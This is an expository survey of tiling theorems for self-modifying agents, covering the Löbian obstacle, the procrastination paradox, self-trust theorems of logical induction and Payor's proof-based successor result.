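# Tiling theorems for bounded agents under logical uncertainty

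## What a tiling theorem says and why proof alone did not deliver one

A tiling theorem gives conditions under which an agent that could rewrite itself, or build another agent to carry on its work, has no reason to change its goals or its way of deciding. The subject draws on mathematical logic and decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Much of the work has come from people at or near the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Their motive was safety, since a safeguard is of little use if the program can edit its own code and has a reason to remove the safeguard. Since about 2015, these researchers have worked on the hard version of the problem, in which agents cannot work out every consequence of their beliefs.

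Suppose a program can overwrite its own code. It has a harmless default behaviour, such as doing nothing, and a cleverer component, which its designers do not fully trust, that proposes better actions. Each proposal comes with a formal proof that the action has at least as much expected utility (the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes) as the default. The program checks the proof, takes the action if the proof is valid, and otherwise falls back on the default. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) calls this the suggester-verifier architecture and treats self-replacement like any other action. The question is whether the program can accept a proposal to overwrite itself with a new program that works in the same way but has a better source of proposals.

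### Tiling, trustor and trustee

This report takes its vocabulary from *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), which divides an agent's life into moments, each with a single decision to make. A moment that could modify another is the trustor, and the moment it could modify is the trustee. The trustor trusts the trustee if, given the opportunity, it does not prefer to modify the trustee. A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them, which means that earlier moments trust later ones. The trustee may be a later version of the same agent or a new agent that the first one builds, and "successor" means either. The word "tiling" comes from *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013), which modelled agents that approve building agents very like themselves, including in their goals, so that the pattern repeats like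 tiles on a floor.

Trust in this sense is relative to a set of possible modifications. If the only available edit would halve the successor's speed, the program turns it down and so trusts its successor relative to that edit, which tells us almost nothing. If the set also includes an edit that changes which proofs the successor accepts, the program may no longer trust its successor relative to that set. A tiling theorem has to specify the edits it covers, and it is interesting only if some of them could destroy the property in question.

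A desirable property usually doesn't tile by itself, either. If a program never harms its users, that may depend on its goals, its proof checker and its rule for choosing among actions. If any of these can drift, the argument for the property fails. Demski and colleagues therefore ask whether the whole abstract description of an agent's architecture tiles. They leave out details such as the hardware, provided that it runs the software faithfully.

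### Why the parent cannot just run its successor

A parent agent can test a successor as simple as a thermostat by simulating it, but this fails when the successor is meant to think better than its parent. Simulating the successor on one observation takes about as much computation as running it, and the parent would have to do this for every observation the successor might ever make. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, add that a parent able to do this would already know all of the successor's actions, so the successor would not be smarter in any way.

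Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this observation the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict agents smarter than they are. For tiling, the principle requires that a result not depend on the trustor predicting exactly what the trustee will do. The trustor has to reason from general features of the trustee, such as its goals and how it checks its conclusions. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, compares this to driving to an unfamiliar city, where the traveller plans the route beforehand but leaves the individual steps to a future self.

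Standard decision theory cannot represent such a plan because it assumes that an agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs. *Embedded Agency* points out that, under this assumption, knowing that one's future self will act rationally is the same as knowing the particular optimal policy it will follow. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares concluded that theorists needed another model of abstract reasoning, and they considered formal proof the best one available. They did not expect real agents to act on proofs alone. But a proof can show that every action a successor takes will have some property without identifying any of the actions, which is what the Vingean principle requires.

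### Löb's theorem and the equal successor

Let T be the formal theory in which the program accepts proofs. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, would do. The successor accepts proofs in a theory T′. The program needs a proof in T that overwriting itself is at least as good as its default, and Fallenstein and Soares set out the argument one would like it to use:

1. From the successor's source code, T proves that on any observation the successor will either take its own default action or take an action for which it has found a proof, in T′, that the action is at least as good as that default.
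2. If T′ proves a claim of this kind, the claim is true.
3. So the successor always does at least as well as its own default.
4. Installing the successor and then following the successor's default is, by assumption, at least as good as the parent's old default. So installing the successor is at least as good too.

The parent never finds out which action the successor will take, which satisfies the Vingean principle. The argument depends on the second step, which requires T to prove □φ → φ for every claim φ that one action is at least as good as another, where □φ means "φ has a proof".

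If the successor is to be the parent's equal, T′ has to be the same theory as T, and here a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 gets in the way. In words: if a theory of this strength can prove that a proof of φ would make φ true, then it can already prove φ. In symbols:

if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ

where "T ⊢" means "T proves". So T can prove the second step only for claims that it proves anyway. But the step has to hold for every action the successor might consider, good or bad. T would then prove of every action that it is at least as good as the successor's default, which makes that default the worst policy possible. It gets worse if φ is a plain falsehood such as 0 = 1. The step then amounts to the statement that T is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a theory of this kind proves its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.

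The program therefore rejects a successor exactly as reliable as itself, even though the successor has no flaw. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. Bounding the search for proofs does not obviously remove this obstacle, since a version of Löb's theorem also applies to reasoners with limited resources.

Löb's theorem does not stop the program from accepting a successor with a weaker theory. Suppose T₀ is ZFC and each further theory Tₙ₊₁ is Tₙ plus the axiom that whatever Tₙ proves is true. A program that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the successor uses ZFC, and the same argument can't justify another rewrite. Fallenstein and Soares found this unsatisfying, and it is hard to disagree, because the theory the agent uses to judge its successors gets weaker with each rewrite even as its other abilities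 improve.

Fallenstein and Soares thought more highly of a result that Fallenstein had proved in 2013. It gives an endless sequence of theories that prove only true statements, in which each theory proves that the next is right about a restricted class of claims. These are claims that something holds at every time step, where a computer can check each step; their example is "up to time t, the program has not destroyed the world". If the utilities and the weights on future time steps are computable, the comparison between a new action and the default can take this form, and an agent can justify an endless series of rewrites. But the agent can never hand over to a successor that uses an equally strong theory, because each theory proves the consistency of the next and no consistent theory of this strength proves its own. In 2014 Fallenstein and Soares regarded a fully satisfying solution as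 an open problem. Five years later *Embedded Agency* described the existing results as confined to limited decision procedures such as satisficers, which accept any option above a set threshold. James Payor repaired the proof-based test only in 2025.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, an older design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement, has the same problem and a second one. Its default is to continue as a Gödel machine, but it cannot prove that the machine it would continue as is consistent. An inconsistent machine can prove anything, so it might by luck approve the best possible policy. According to Fallenstein and Soares, the current machine cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that any action is strictly better than its default.

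### What goes wrong when trust comes too easily

Adding the second step to T as an axiom produces an inconsistent theory. An example from Fallenstein and Soares makes the problem easier to see. An agent wants a certain button pressed and does not care when. At each time step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing it will face the same choice again with the same source code. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. It trusts that its later self proves only truths, so it concludes that the button gets pressed in both cases and that waiting is fine. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button.

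This is the procrastination paradox. It relies on the agent having enough trust in its successor's reasoning, and on very little that is specific to formal proof. An agent that reasons in plain ZFC escapes the paradox because the Löbian obstacle prevents it from proving that waiting is safe, so it presses the button. Anyone who removes the obstacle has to check that the paradox does not come back.

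### Probability in place of proof

Real agents seldom have proofs of anything, so the next question is whether the obstacle remains when degrees of belief replace proofs. The relevant beliefs are about facts that follow from what an agent knows but that it has not had time to compute. Uncertainty about such facts is called logical uncertainty. Bloom and Demski's example in *Logical Uncertainty* is whether the googolth digit of pi is odd, where a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros. The definition of pi determines the answer, yet a sensible person who has not done the computation gives a probability of one half that the digit is odd. Ordinary probability theory leaves out logical uncertainty because it assumes that the reasoner is logically omniscient, meaning that it knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

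Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the gap with a box that contains a complicated contraption. A ball dropped into the box comes out of one of two chutes. Probability theory allows for doubt about which contraption is in the box, but not for a reasoner who has the full blueprint and still cannot tell where the ball will emerge. A parent may likewise have every line of its successor's code and not know what the successor will decide.

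The gap is hard to fill. No computable assignment of probabilities agrees with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory. *Embedded Agency* explains that if a reasoner starts from a computable assignment anyway and updates on each new theorem it proves, its beliefs can swing back and forth without settling.

Still, Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, an observation Demski and colleagues credit to Stuart Armstrong in 2013. The theorem's usual proof needs the fact that if a sentence is provable, then it is provable that it is provable. The exact counterpart for probabilities would be a reasoner that knows its own probabilities precisely, but such a reasoner runs into a contradiction with sentences like "my probability for this sentence is below 30 percent". Paul Christiano and colleagues had avoided this problem by letting the reasoner know its own probabilities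 only to within an arbitrarily small error. That error is enough to block the usual proof of Löb's theorem.

A direct counterexample also shows that Löb's theorem fails for probabilities. Here □φ means "I give φ a probability of at least 90 percent", and φ is 0 = 1. A reasonable system can prove that it gives 0 = 1 a probability below 90 percent. It can therefore prove "if I give 0 = 1 at least 90 percent, then 0 = 1", because an implication with a false first half is true. If Löb's theorem held for probabilities, the system would have to prove 0 = 1, and it does not. A system that works with proofs cannot make the same argument, because it would first have to prove that 0 = 1 has no proof. That is the statement of its own consistency, which it cannot prove by Gödel's theorem.

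*Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*, a later forum post, also concludes that the Löbian obstacle does not block probabilistic self-trust, but it adds that some useful results about cooperation between agents that read each other's code rest on Löb's theorem and do not carry over directly. Removing the obstacle also does not establish a tiling theorem, and Demski and colleagues note that Armstrong gave no positive tiling result. Christiano and colleagues had shown by a fixed-point argument that a suitable assignment of probabilities exists, but the argument gives no way to compute it and so is of little help to a bounded agent. Fallenstein and Soares report that their system falls into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as the proof-based ones. This does not conflict with Armstrong's result, which removed a reason for refusing to trust an equal. The paradox shows that an agent that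 trusts its successor only because nothing forbids it may keep leaving the button for the successor to press.

### Beliefs and choices

Demski and colleagues see four uses for a positive theorem. It would show that an AI system's safety properties last through its successors. It is also a test of rationality for agents in general, since a decision theory that recommends its own replacement is in some sense inconsistent. It bears on when people can justifiably rely on an AI system's decisions, with the human as trustor and the system as trustee. Finally, it bears on corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, where the system is the trustor and the human is the trustee. They add that tiling theorems are far from giving practical advice on any of these.

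Causal decision theory, which tells an agent to judge an action by what it brings about, fails the test of rationality in Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will leave behind a small sum beside the box. The contents of the box are already settled when the agent chooses, so the causal agent takes both and finds the box empty. If it could have rewritten itself before the predictor examined it, it would have made its later self leave the small sum. It would have done so even though its earlier and later selves agree about every fact of the case, including how good the predictor is.

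A tiling theorem for agents that reason with probabilities has to give the trustor grounds for trusting both the successor's beliefs and its choices. To trust the beliefs, the trustor should expect the probabilities that the successor reaches with more time and computation to be ones the trustor would adopt now if it could see them. Logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted, gives a result of this sort. To trust the choices, the trustor should expect the successor's decision rule to turn those beliefs into actions the trustor would not want to change.

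## How a logical inductor comes to trust its own future beliefs

Logical induction treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) attaches to every sentence φ of a formal language a share that is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner that gives φ a probability of 50 percent on some day has to buy or sell shares at 50 cents that day, so others can make money from its bad beliefs. The only requirement is that no reasonably fast betting strategy can make unlimited money while risking a limited amount. The reasoner's trust in its own later beliefs follows from this requirement and doesn't have to be added as an axiom. In the case of formal proof, adding such an axiom made the theory inconsistent.

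### Shares, traders and the criterion

Here, a market is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. The price of a sentence φ on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is the probability the reasoner gives φ that day. A deductive process runs alongside the market and releases more proved sentences over time. In the standard example, by day n it has released every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner sees these releases and should give sentences good prices long before their proofs arrive.

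Each trader is a program that outputs a strategy for buying and selling shares on each day n. The size of each order may depend on all prices up to and including that day's, but it must vary continuously with them, so a trader cannot jump from buying to selling at one exact price. The program must also write out its strategy in time polynomial in n, meaning within some fixed power of n such as n³. Traders that meet this time limit are called efficiently computable.

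The deductive process may never settle the sentences a trader holds shares in, so Garrabrant and colleagues value the shares in every plausible world. A plausible world is an assignment of true and false to sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything the process has released so far. Suppose a trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all, and the process then releases "φ or ψ". At least one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10, even if neither sentence is ever proved.

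A trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, describe this more loosely as ruling out unbounded profit for polynomial-time strategies with finite risk tolerance. A reasoner that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever is not a logical inductor. A trader can buy one share a day, risking only the money it spends before the proof appears, and then make a certain profit of 50 cents on every new share.

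Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability by arguing that a rational person's odds should not let a bookmaker arrange a sure loss, known as a Dutch book. But a bookmaker who knows a single logical fact that the person has not worked out can arrange one, so only a logically omniscient person is safe. Logical induction sets a weaker standard, which protects the reasoner only against bookmakers who compute efficiently.

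Many properties of a logical inductor can be proved from the criterion, usually by describing a trader who would profit if the property failed. For example, prices converge, because if the price of φ fell below 0.4 and rose above 0.6 infinitely often, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.

Self-trust depends mainly on how inductors learn patterns. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer and longer to run as its input n grows. The claim "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down for each n but slow to check. A logical inductor's price for the nth claim on day n still approaches $1, because otherwise a trader could keep buying these claims cheaply and collect $1 whenever a run finished. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who begins to believe Ramanujan's next unproved formula before he can prove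 it, once he has verified enough of the earlier ones.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

To show that logical inductors exist, Garrabrant and colleagues construct one. The core of the construction is a routine, MarketMaker, that sets prices against a single trader whose strategy it can inspect. It relies on a rule for adjusting a price list V:

new price of φ = V(φ) + (shares of φ the trader buys at prices V), cut off at 0 and 1

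Sales count as negative purchases. Because the orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a price list that the rule leaves unchanged. At those prices, φ must cost $1 if the trader buys it and $0 if the trader sells it. A share is always worth between $0 and $1, so the trader gains nothing in any world.

Without continuity there might be no such prices. For example, a trader could buy the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" when its price is below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or above, and it would make money whatever the price. A trader with continuous orders has to taper off its purchases before it starts to sell, so at some price in between it does neither.

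MarketMaker outputs fractions close enough to the fixed point that the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, which adds up to less than $1 over all time.

The rest of the construction combines all the efficient traders into one:

1. The algorithm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit, and cuts off any program that overruns its limit. Every efficiently computable trader appears somewhere on this list.
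2. It makes copies of each trader with loss limits of $1, $2, $3 and so on. A copy scales down its orders whenever they could take it past its limit in some plausible world.
3. On day n it adds up the orders of the first n traders on the list, giving the copy of trader k with loss limit b a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. The weights shrink fast enough that the combined trader never loses more than $2.
4. MarketMaker sets the day's prices against this combined trader.

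If some efficient trader exploited the resulting market, the combined trader would exploit it too, since a small fixed fraction of an unbounded profit is still unbounded. But MarketMaker keeps the combined trader's profit below $1, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

The algorithm is computable but far too slow to use. MarketMaker finds its prices by going through all finite lists of sentences and fractions, and it tests each candidate against every way of assigning true and false to the sentences the trader trades. With 30 sentences, there are more than a billion assignments per candidate. Garrabrant and colleagues give no running time because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. They call their account of logical uncertainty "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

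Some of the slowness is unavoidable. If an inductor ran in polynomial time, a trader could compute the price of the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" in advance and place a fixed order on the winning side. A fixed order does not react to prices, so it satisfies the continuity rule, and the trader would exploit the market. A logical inductor therefore has to use more computing time than every trader it guards against. It is a bounded reasoner in that it runs on a computer and does not know all the consequences of its axioms, but it still needs a lot of computing time.

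### Expecting one's own later estimates

A computer can work out next year's price of φ by running the algorithm for long enough. So "next year's price of φ is above 0.7" is a claim about a long computation, and the market prices it like any other. This is how an inductor can have beliefs about its later beliefs.

To compare a quantity today with an estimate of it tomorrow, we need expected values as well as probabilities. Let X be a quantity between 0 and 1 that some formula defines, such as the output of a slow program. The inductor's expectation of X on day n is an average of n prices:

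Eₙ(X) = (1/n) · [ Pₙ("X > 0") + Pₙ("X > 1/n") + … + Pₙ("X > (n−1)/n") ]

If the inductor on day 4 prices the claims that X exceeds 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 at 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, its expectation of X is the average of those prices, 0.65. This average always lies between 0 and 1, even if the inductor has not yet learned that X has only one value.

The results also use a deferral function f, which maps each day n to a later day f(n). A program must be able to compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n) itself, as is the case for n + 1 and 2ⁿ. This limit lets an efficient trader recognise, on day f(n), that the nth question is due. Below, m stands for f(n).

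Theorem 4.12.1, which Garrabrant and colleagues call Expected Future Expectations, covers any deferral function f and any efficiently computable sequence X₁, X₂, … of quantities between 0 and 1:

Eₙ(Xₙ) ≈ Eₙ(Eₘ(Xₙ))

The sign ≈ means the gap between the two sides shrinks to zero as n grows. The definitions of the quantities have to be quick to write down, though their values may take far longer to compute.

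The proof works backwards from day m. Traders can see that day's prices and bet on claims about them, so the inductor learns accurate beliefs about its own current expectations. Xₙ and "the expectation of Xₙ on day m" therefore have nearly the same price on day m. If their prices on day n differed by more than some fixed amount infinitely often, a trader could profit by buying the cheaper one, selling the more expensive one, and undoing both trades on day m. So the difference between their day-n prices must go to zero as n grows.

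Theorem 4.12.2, No Expected Net Update, is the same result for sentences: Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ(Pₘ(φₙ)). If today's inductor gives even chances to a later price of 0.9 and a later price of 0.3, its price today must be about 0.6. Ordinary probability theory imposes the same condition on a reasoner awaiting new evidence, but it assumes logical omniscience, whereas the theorem covers a reasoner that changes its mind by thinking for longer.

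Agreement on average is still a weak kind of trust. A reasoner could expect its later price to be 0.9 or 0.3 with equal chance and regard the difference as noise, so that φ is 60 percent likely in both cases. Its average would be right, and it would have no reason to adopt the later price if it learned it. Theorem 4.12.3, No Expected Net Update under Conditionals, rules this out:

Eₙ(Xₙ · wₘ) ≈ Eₙ(Eₘ(Xₙ) · wₘ)

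Here wₘ is a weight between 0 and 1 that an efficient program can express as a continuous formula in the market's prices up to day m. If the weight is 1 when the later price is 0.9 and 0 when it is 0.3, then for the reasoner that sees only noise, the left side is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and the right side is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. A logical inductor cannot maintain this mismatch in its beliefs about itself for long.

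### The self-trust theorem

Theorem 4.12.4, Self-Trust, applies this idea to a threshold. It uses a softened test of whether x is greater than y, with a margin δ greater than zero:

- Ind_δ(x > y) = 0 if x ≤ y
- Ind_δ(x > y) = (x − y)/δ if x lies between y and y + δ
- Ind_δ(x > y) = 1 if x is greater than y + δ

With y = 0.8 and δ = 0.01, a price of 0.79 scores 0, a price of 0.805 scores one half, and any price above 0.81 scores 1.

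Let f be a deferral function, φ₁, φ₂, … an efficiently computable sequence of sentences, and δ₁, δ₂, … an efficiently computable sequence of positive fractions. Let p₁, p₂, … be fractional probabilities, where an efficient program can express each pₙ as a continuous formula in the prices up to day n. Write 1(φₙ) for the quantity that is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false, and let

wₙ = Ind_δₙ( Pₘ(φₙ) > pₙ )

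Then

Eₙ( 1(φₙ) · wₙ ) ≳ pₙ · Eₙ( wₙ )

where ≳ means that any shortfall of the left side shrinks to zero as n grows. Dividing both sides by Eₙ(wₙ) gives the informal reading: if the inductor supposes that it will later give φ a probability above p, it now gives φ a probability of at least about p.

Suppose the inductor prices φ at 0.6 today, gives an even chance to later prices of 0.9 and 0.3, and then learns only that its later self will price φ above 0.8. With δ = 0.01, the weight is 1 if the later price is 0.9 and 0 if it is 0.3, so its expected value is 0.5. By the theorem, the expected value of 1(φ) times the weight is at least 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Dividing by 0.5 gives 0.8, so the inductor must move from 0.6 to at least 0.8. By Theorem 4.12.3, the new value in this example is 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9, because 0.9 is the only later price above the threshold that it considered possible. Philosophers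 study conditions of this form as principles of deference.

Dividing by the expected weight magnifies any error in the inequality, especially when the weight is small. If the inductor thinks a high later price fairly likely, with an expected weight of 0.5, an error of 0.01 becomes only 0.02. With an expected weight of 0.001, the same error becomes 10, which could make the result uninformative. The theorem therefore offers little guidance about what to think on learning that one's later self will reach a conclusion that now seems almost impossible, unless n is large enough that the error is small even compared with the weight.

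In the proof-based setting, Löb's theorem stopped the parent from assuming that whatever its equal proves is true. A logical inductor learns the corresponding assumption, that whatever its later self believes to degree p is likely to degree p. It learns to trust its axioms in a similar way. For any computable function g, however fast it grows, an inductor over Peano arithmetic comes to give a probability near 1 to the claim that no contradiction has a proof of g(n) symbols or fewer. But its probability that Peano arithmetic is consistent, with no limit on proof length, never approaches 1. The inductor doesn't need the general guarantee that Gödel's and Löb's theorems forbid in either case.

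### Why the threshold has to be soft

The self-trust theorem would be false with a sharp threshold. Using Gödel's method for building self-referring sentences, let φₙ be the claim that the price of φₙ on day m will be below 0.5. If that price is 0.5 or more, φₙ is false. The inductor learns this pattern, so its price for "φₙ is true, and its later price is 0.5 or more" goes to zero.

On day m, traders would buy φₙ alone if it cost clearly less than 50 cents and sell it if it cost clearly more, and the price ends up so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on. By Theorem 4.12.2, today's price is also about 0.5. Today's inductor therefore assigns a probability of about 0.5 to the later price being 0.5 or more. Self-trust with a sharp threshold at "0.5 or more" would require the left side to be at least 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but it is 0.

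The softened test avoids the contradiction because it weights a later price by how far it is above the threshold. The later price of φₙ exceeds 0.5 by so little, even compared with δₙ, that the expected weight and both sides of the inequality go to zero. If we lower the threshold to 0.48 and keep a margin of 0.01, a later price near 0.5 gets full weight whether it is above or below 0.5. The left side is then about 0.5 and the right side about 0.48, so the inequality holds.

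So the inductor gives φₙ a probability near zero conditional on its later price being exactly 0.5, and about one half conditional on that price being very close to 0.5. Garrabrant and colleagues consider this more desirable than unconditional trust, because when a sentence is about the inductor's own later belief, the inductor can know in advance that a particular belief would be mistaken.

### The trader who profits from distrust

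Suppose an inductor did not trust its later self in the sense of Theorem 4.12.4. Then the left side of the inequality would fall short by at least some fixed amount, say 10 cents, on infinitely many days. Suppose that on one such day the threshold is 0.8 and the market prices the weight w at 50 cents. The product of φ and w should then cost at least 40 cents, but it costs only 30. (In practice a trader buys such quantities as bundles of shares in sentences like "X > i/n".) The trader buys one unit of the product for 30 cents, sells 0.8 units of w for 40 cents, and waits for day m with the 10 cents in hand.

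If φ trades at 70 cents on day m, the weight is 0. Both positions are then worthless at market prices, and the trader keeps its 10 cents. If φ trades at 85 cents, the weight is 1. The trader sells the product for 85 cents and buys back 0.8 units of w for 80 cents, which adds 5 cents to its profit. If φ trades between 80 and 81 cents, the weight is a fraction, but the product still sells for at least what the buyback costs. Apart from small errors in how the market prices claims about itself, the trader gains at least 10 cents every time, without having to find out whether φ is true.

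The published proof is less direct. Garrabrant and colleagues first show that the inequality holds on day m, when the inductor's estimates of its own prices are almost exact. They then apply a general result about combinations of shares. If a combination will always reach at least a certain price later, the inductor learns to price it at least that high now.

A trader that repeats the bet also has to stay within a budget. Suppose that each day it spends $1 on a position, and that it can sell the position bought on day k for $2, but only on day 4k. By day 100 it has spent $100 and sold 25 positions for $50, so it is $50 in debt, and the debt keeps growing. Although every trade makes money, the trader's net worth may have no lower bound, so it does not exploit the market. The trader can avoid this problem by capping the total size of its open positions and taking on new ones only as old ones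 pay off. Its profits still grow without limit, which contradicts the assumption that the market is a logical inductor, though they may grow very slowly if the payoff days are far apart.

### What kind of trust this is

The theorem holds only in the limit, because traders have unlimited time to get rich. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if all of its prices on day 23 are set to zero, since traders can make only a finite profit from a finite number of bad days. So no theorem about all logical inductors can guarantee that the inductor of day 23 trusts the inductor of day 24. Also, no computable function gives, in general, the time it takes for the prices of provable sentences to become accurate.

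The restriction to efficiently computable sequences matters for a similar reason. The guarantee applies to a whole family of questions that an efficient program can write down one after another. It doesn't cover a single question, such as whether the googolth digit of pi is odd, on any particular day. To apply the guarantee to its own decisions, an agent must fit them into such a family.

These theorems also assume that the later self is the same algorithm run on a later day, with the same deductive process and traders. Theorem 4.12.4 therefore gives an agent no reason to trust a successor that forms beliefs in a different way.

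Even when the algorithm stays unchanged, this trust covers only its beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues state that theirs is "not a decision-making algorithm". Let Xₙ be the utility that an agent will receive. Theorem 4.12.1 ensures that the agent does not expect its estimate of Xₙ to drift up or down as it thinks for longer. But an agent that can rewrite its later self needs to know whether Xₙ would be higher if the later self chose its actions by another rule, and the theorem does not establish this.

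## Three tests for accepting a successor: proof, expected value and deference

An agent may accept a successor because it has proved that the successor will behave well, because it expects that no available edit would make things better, or because it thinks the successor's judgement is better than its own. People who write about tiling call all three "trust", but a successor can pass one of these tests and fail another. The Löbian obstacle arises when the agent requires a proof. A logical inductor's trust in its later prices is a form of deference.

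### Asking for a proof

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a forum post by cousin_it (2017), uses a toy problem to show how far a proof-based program can get around the obstacle. Either someone offers a program X chocolate, or someone shows it the source code of another program Y and asks whether it accepts Y as its successor. X should take the chocolate, and so should every later program in any chain of accepted successors. Taking the chocolate stands for whatever safety property the designers care about. A program that takes the chocolate can meet this requirement by refusing every successor or by accepting only exact copies of itself, but then it could never approve an improvement.

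James Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, starts from this definition:

good(X): in every finite chain of programs that starts with X and in which each program accepts the next, every program takes the chocolate.

His first program, Bot, takes the chocolate and accepts Y if a fixed theory T proves good(Y). Anyone who believes what T proves can see that Bot is good. T itself can't prove it. A program is good exactly when it takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors, so

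good(Bot) ↔ for every Y, □good(Y) → good(Y)

If T proved the right-hand side, it would also prove the case where Y refuses chocolate. For that Y, good(Y) is false, like 0 = 1, so T would in effect prove its own consistency. Because of the Löbian obstacle, a consistent T therefore never proves good(Bot), and Bot rejects a copy of itself.

Payor's repair adds one more □:

good′(X): X takes the chocolate, and for every Y that X accepts, T proves good′(Y).

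The revised program, Bot′, takes the chocolate and accepts Y if T proves good′(Y). For Bot′ the condition becomes

good′(Bot′) ↔ for every Y, □good′(Y) → □good′(Y)

The two halves of the implication are now the same, so T proves it immediately and Bot′ accepts itself. The definition of good′ mentions good′ only inside a □, so a standard method in logic can turn it into an ordinary sentence. Different sentences can fit the definition, but by Löb's theorem they are all provably equivalent, so it doesn't matter which one a program uses.

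Bot′ accepts every successor that Bot accepts, and it also accepts Bot. Its chains of successors are safe if T proves only truths. Suppose good′(X) holds and X accepts Y. Then T proves good′(Y), so good′(Y) is true and Y takes the chocolate. The same argument applies to whatever Y accepts. But this argument uses the soundness of T at every link, and T cannot prove its own soundness. Bot′ proves only that each successor it accepts will in turn demand a proof, which is enough to satisfy the revised definition.

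Payor credits the idea to a forum writer called Giles, who had suggested it 13 years earlier. cousin_it had also found a program X that accepts itself. X accepts a program Y if Peano arithmetic proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on.

A similar-looking rule fails badly. Suppose X accepts Y whenever Peano arithmetic proves "if X never loses, then Y never loses". Let Y be a program that refuses chocolate, and let A be the claim that X accepts Y. If A is true, X loses, so the quoted sentence is true simply because its first half is false. A proof of A would therefore give a proof of the quoted sentence, and X would accept Y. So Peano arithmetic proves □A → A. By Löb's theorem it also proves A, so X accepts a successor that refuses chocolate.

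Bot′ still rejects some sensible successors. Payor's example is a program that accepts Y if T proves that a proof of good′(Y) exists. Anyone who believes T would consider this as safe as having the proof itself. For Bot′ to accept the program, T would have to prove □□good′(Y) → □good′(Y) for every Y. If Y refuses chocolate, this means that if T proves that 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1 has a proof. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove its own inconsistency, which no sound theory does. Payor concludes that he has not enabled his program to trust its own theory. The repair works because an extra □ could be added just before another search for proofs.

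Payor suspects that the underlying problem is proof length. Bot needs a single proof of fixed length that proofs of every length are reliable. For any limit k, T can prove that its proofs of up to k symbols are reliable by checking them one by one, though writing out the check may take far more than k symbols. Payor observes that Löb's theorem no longer works if, at every level, slightly longer proofs can show that shorter ones are reliable, but he says he has no clear explanation of why. Bot′ needs only a short proof that whenever a new successor appears, there will be a proof, of whatever length, that it is acceptable. Payor hopes this is a general principle but has not shown that it is.

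The problem also omits the computational limits that make tiling hard for bounded agents. cousin_it gives X an oracle that reports whether Peano arithmetic proves a sentence, expressly to avoid dealing with logical uncertainty. Payor's programs likewise accept a successor whenever a proof exists, however long, though he expects the argument to adapt to programs that search for proofs.

### Comparing expected values

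The definition of trust that Demski and colleagues use asks for no proof. If M is the set of available edits and u is the trustor's utility, the trustor trusts the trustee when

E(u | leave the trustee alone) ≥ E(u | make edit m), for every m in M

where E is the trustor's own expectation.

Suppose u is 1 if the successor takes the chocolate and 0 if it doesn't, and the trustor gives a 95 percent probability to the successor taking it. If every available edit would lower that probability, the trustor trusts the successor, although it has no proof and sees a 5 percent chance of failure. Bot′ would reject this successor for lack of a proof, but it accepts any successor that comes with the right proof, even if a simple edit would make it far more useful.

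In 2024, the year before Payor's post, Demski explained why he had lost interest in the proof-based approach. He thought probabilistic tiling results could be strong enough, and that they would need solutions that looked much less suspicious. He also thought expected-value maximisation described agents better. Finally, he preferred proving safety properties of a system as a whole to having the system prove that each of its actions is safe. The theorist, not the system, would have to prove that these properties tile under reasonable assumptions, and would then check what happens when the assumptions are only roughly true. He still expected reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents.

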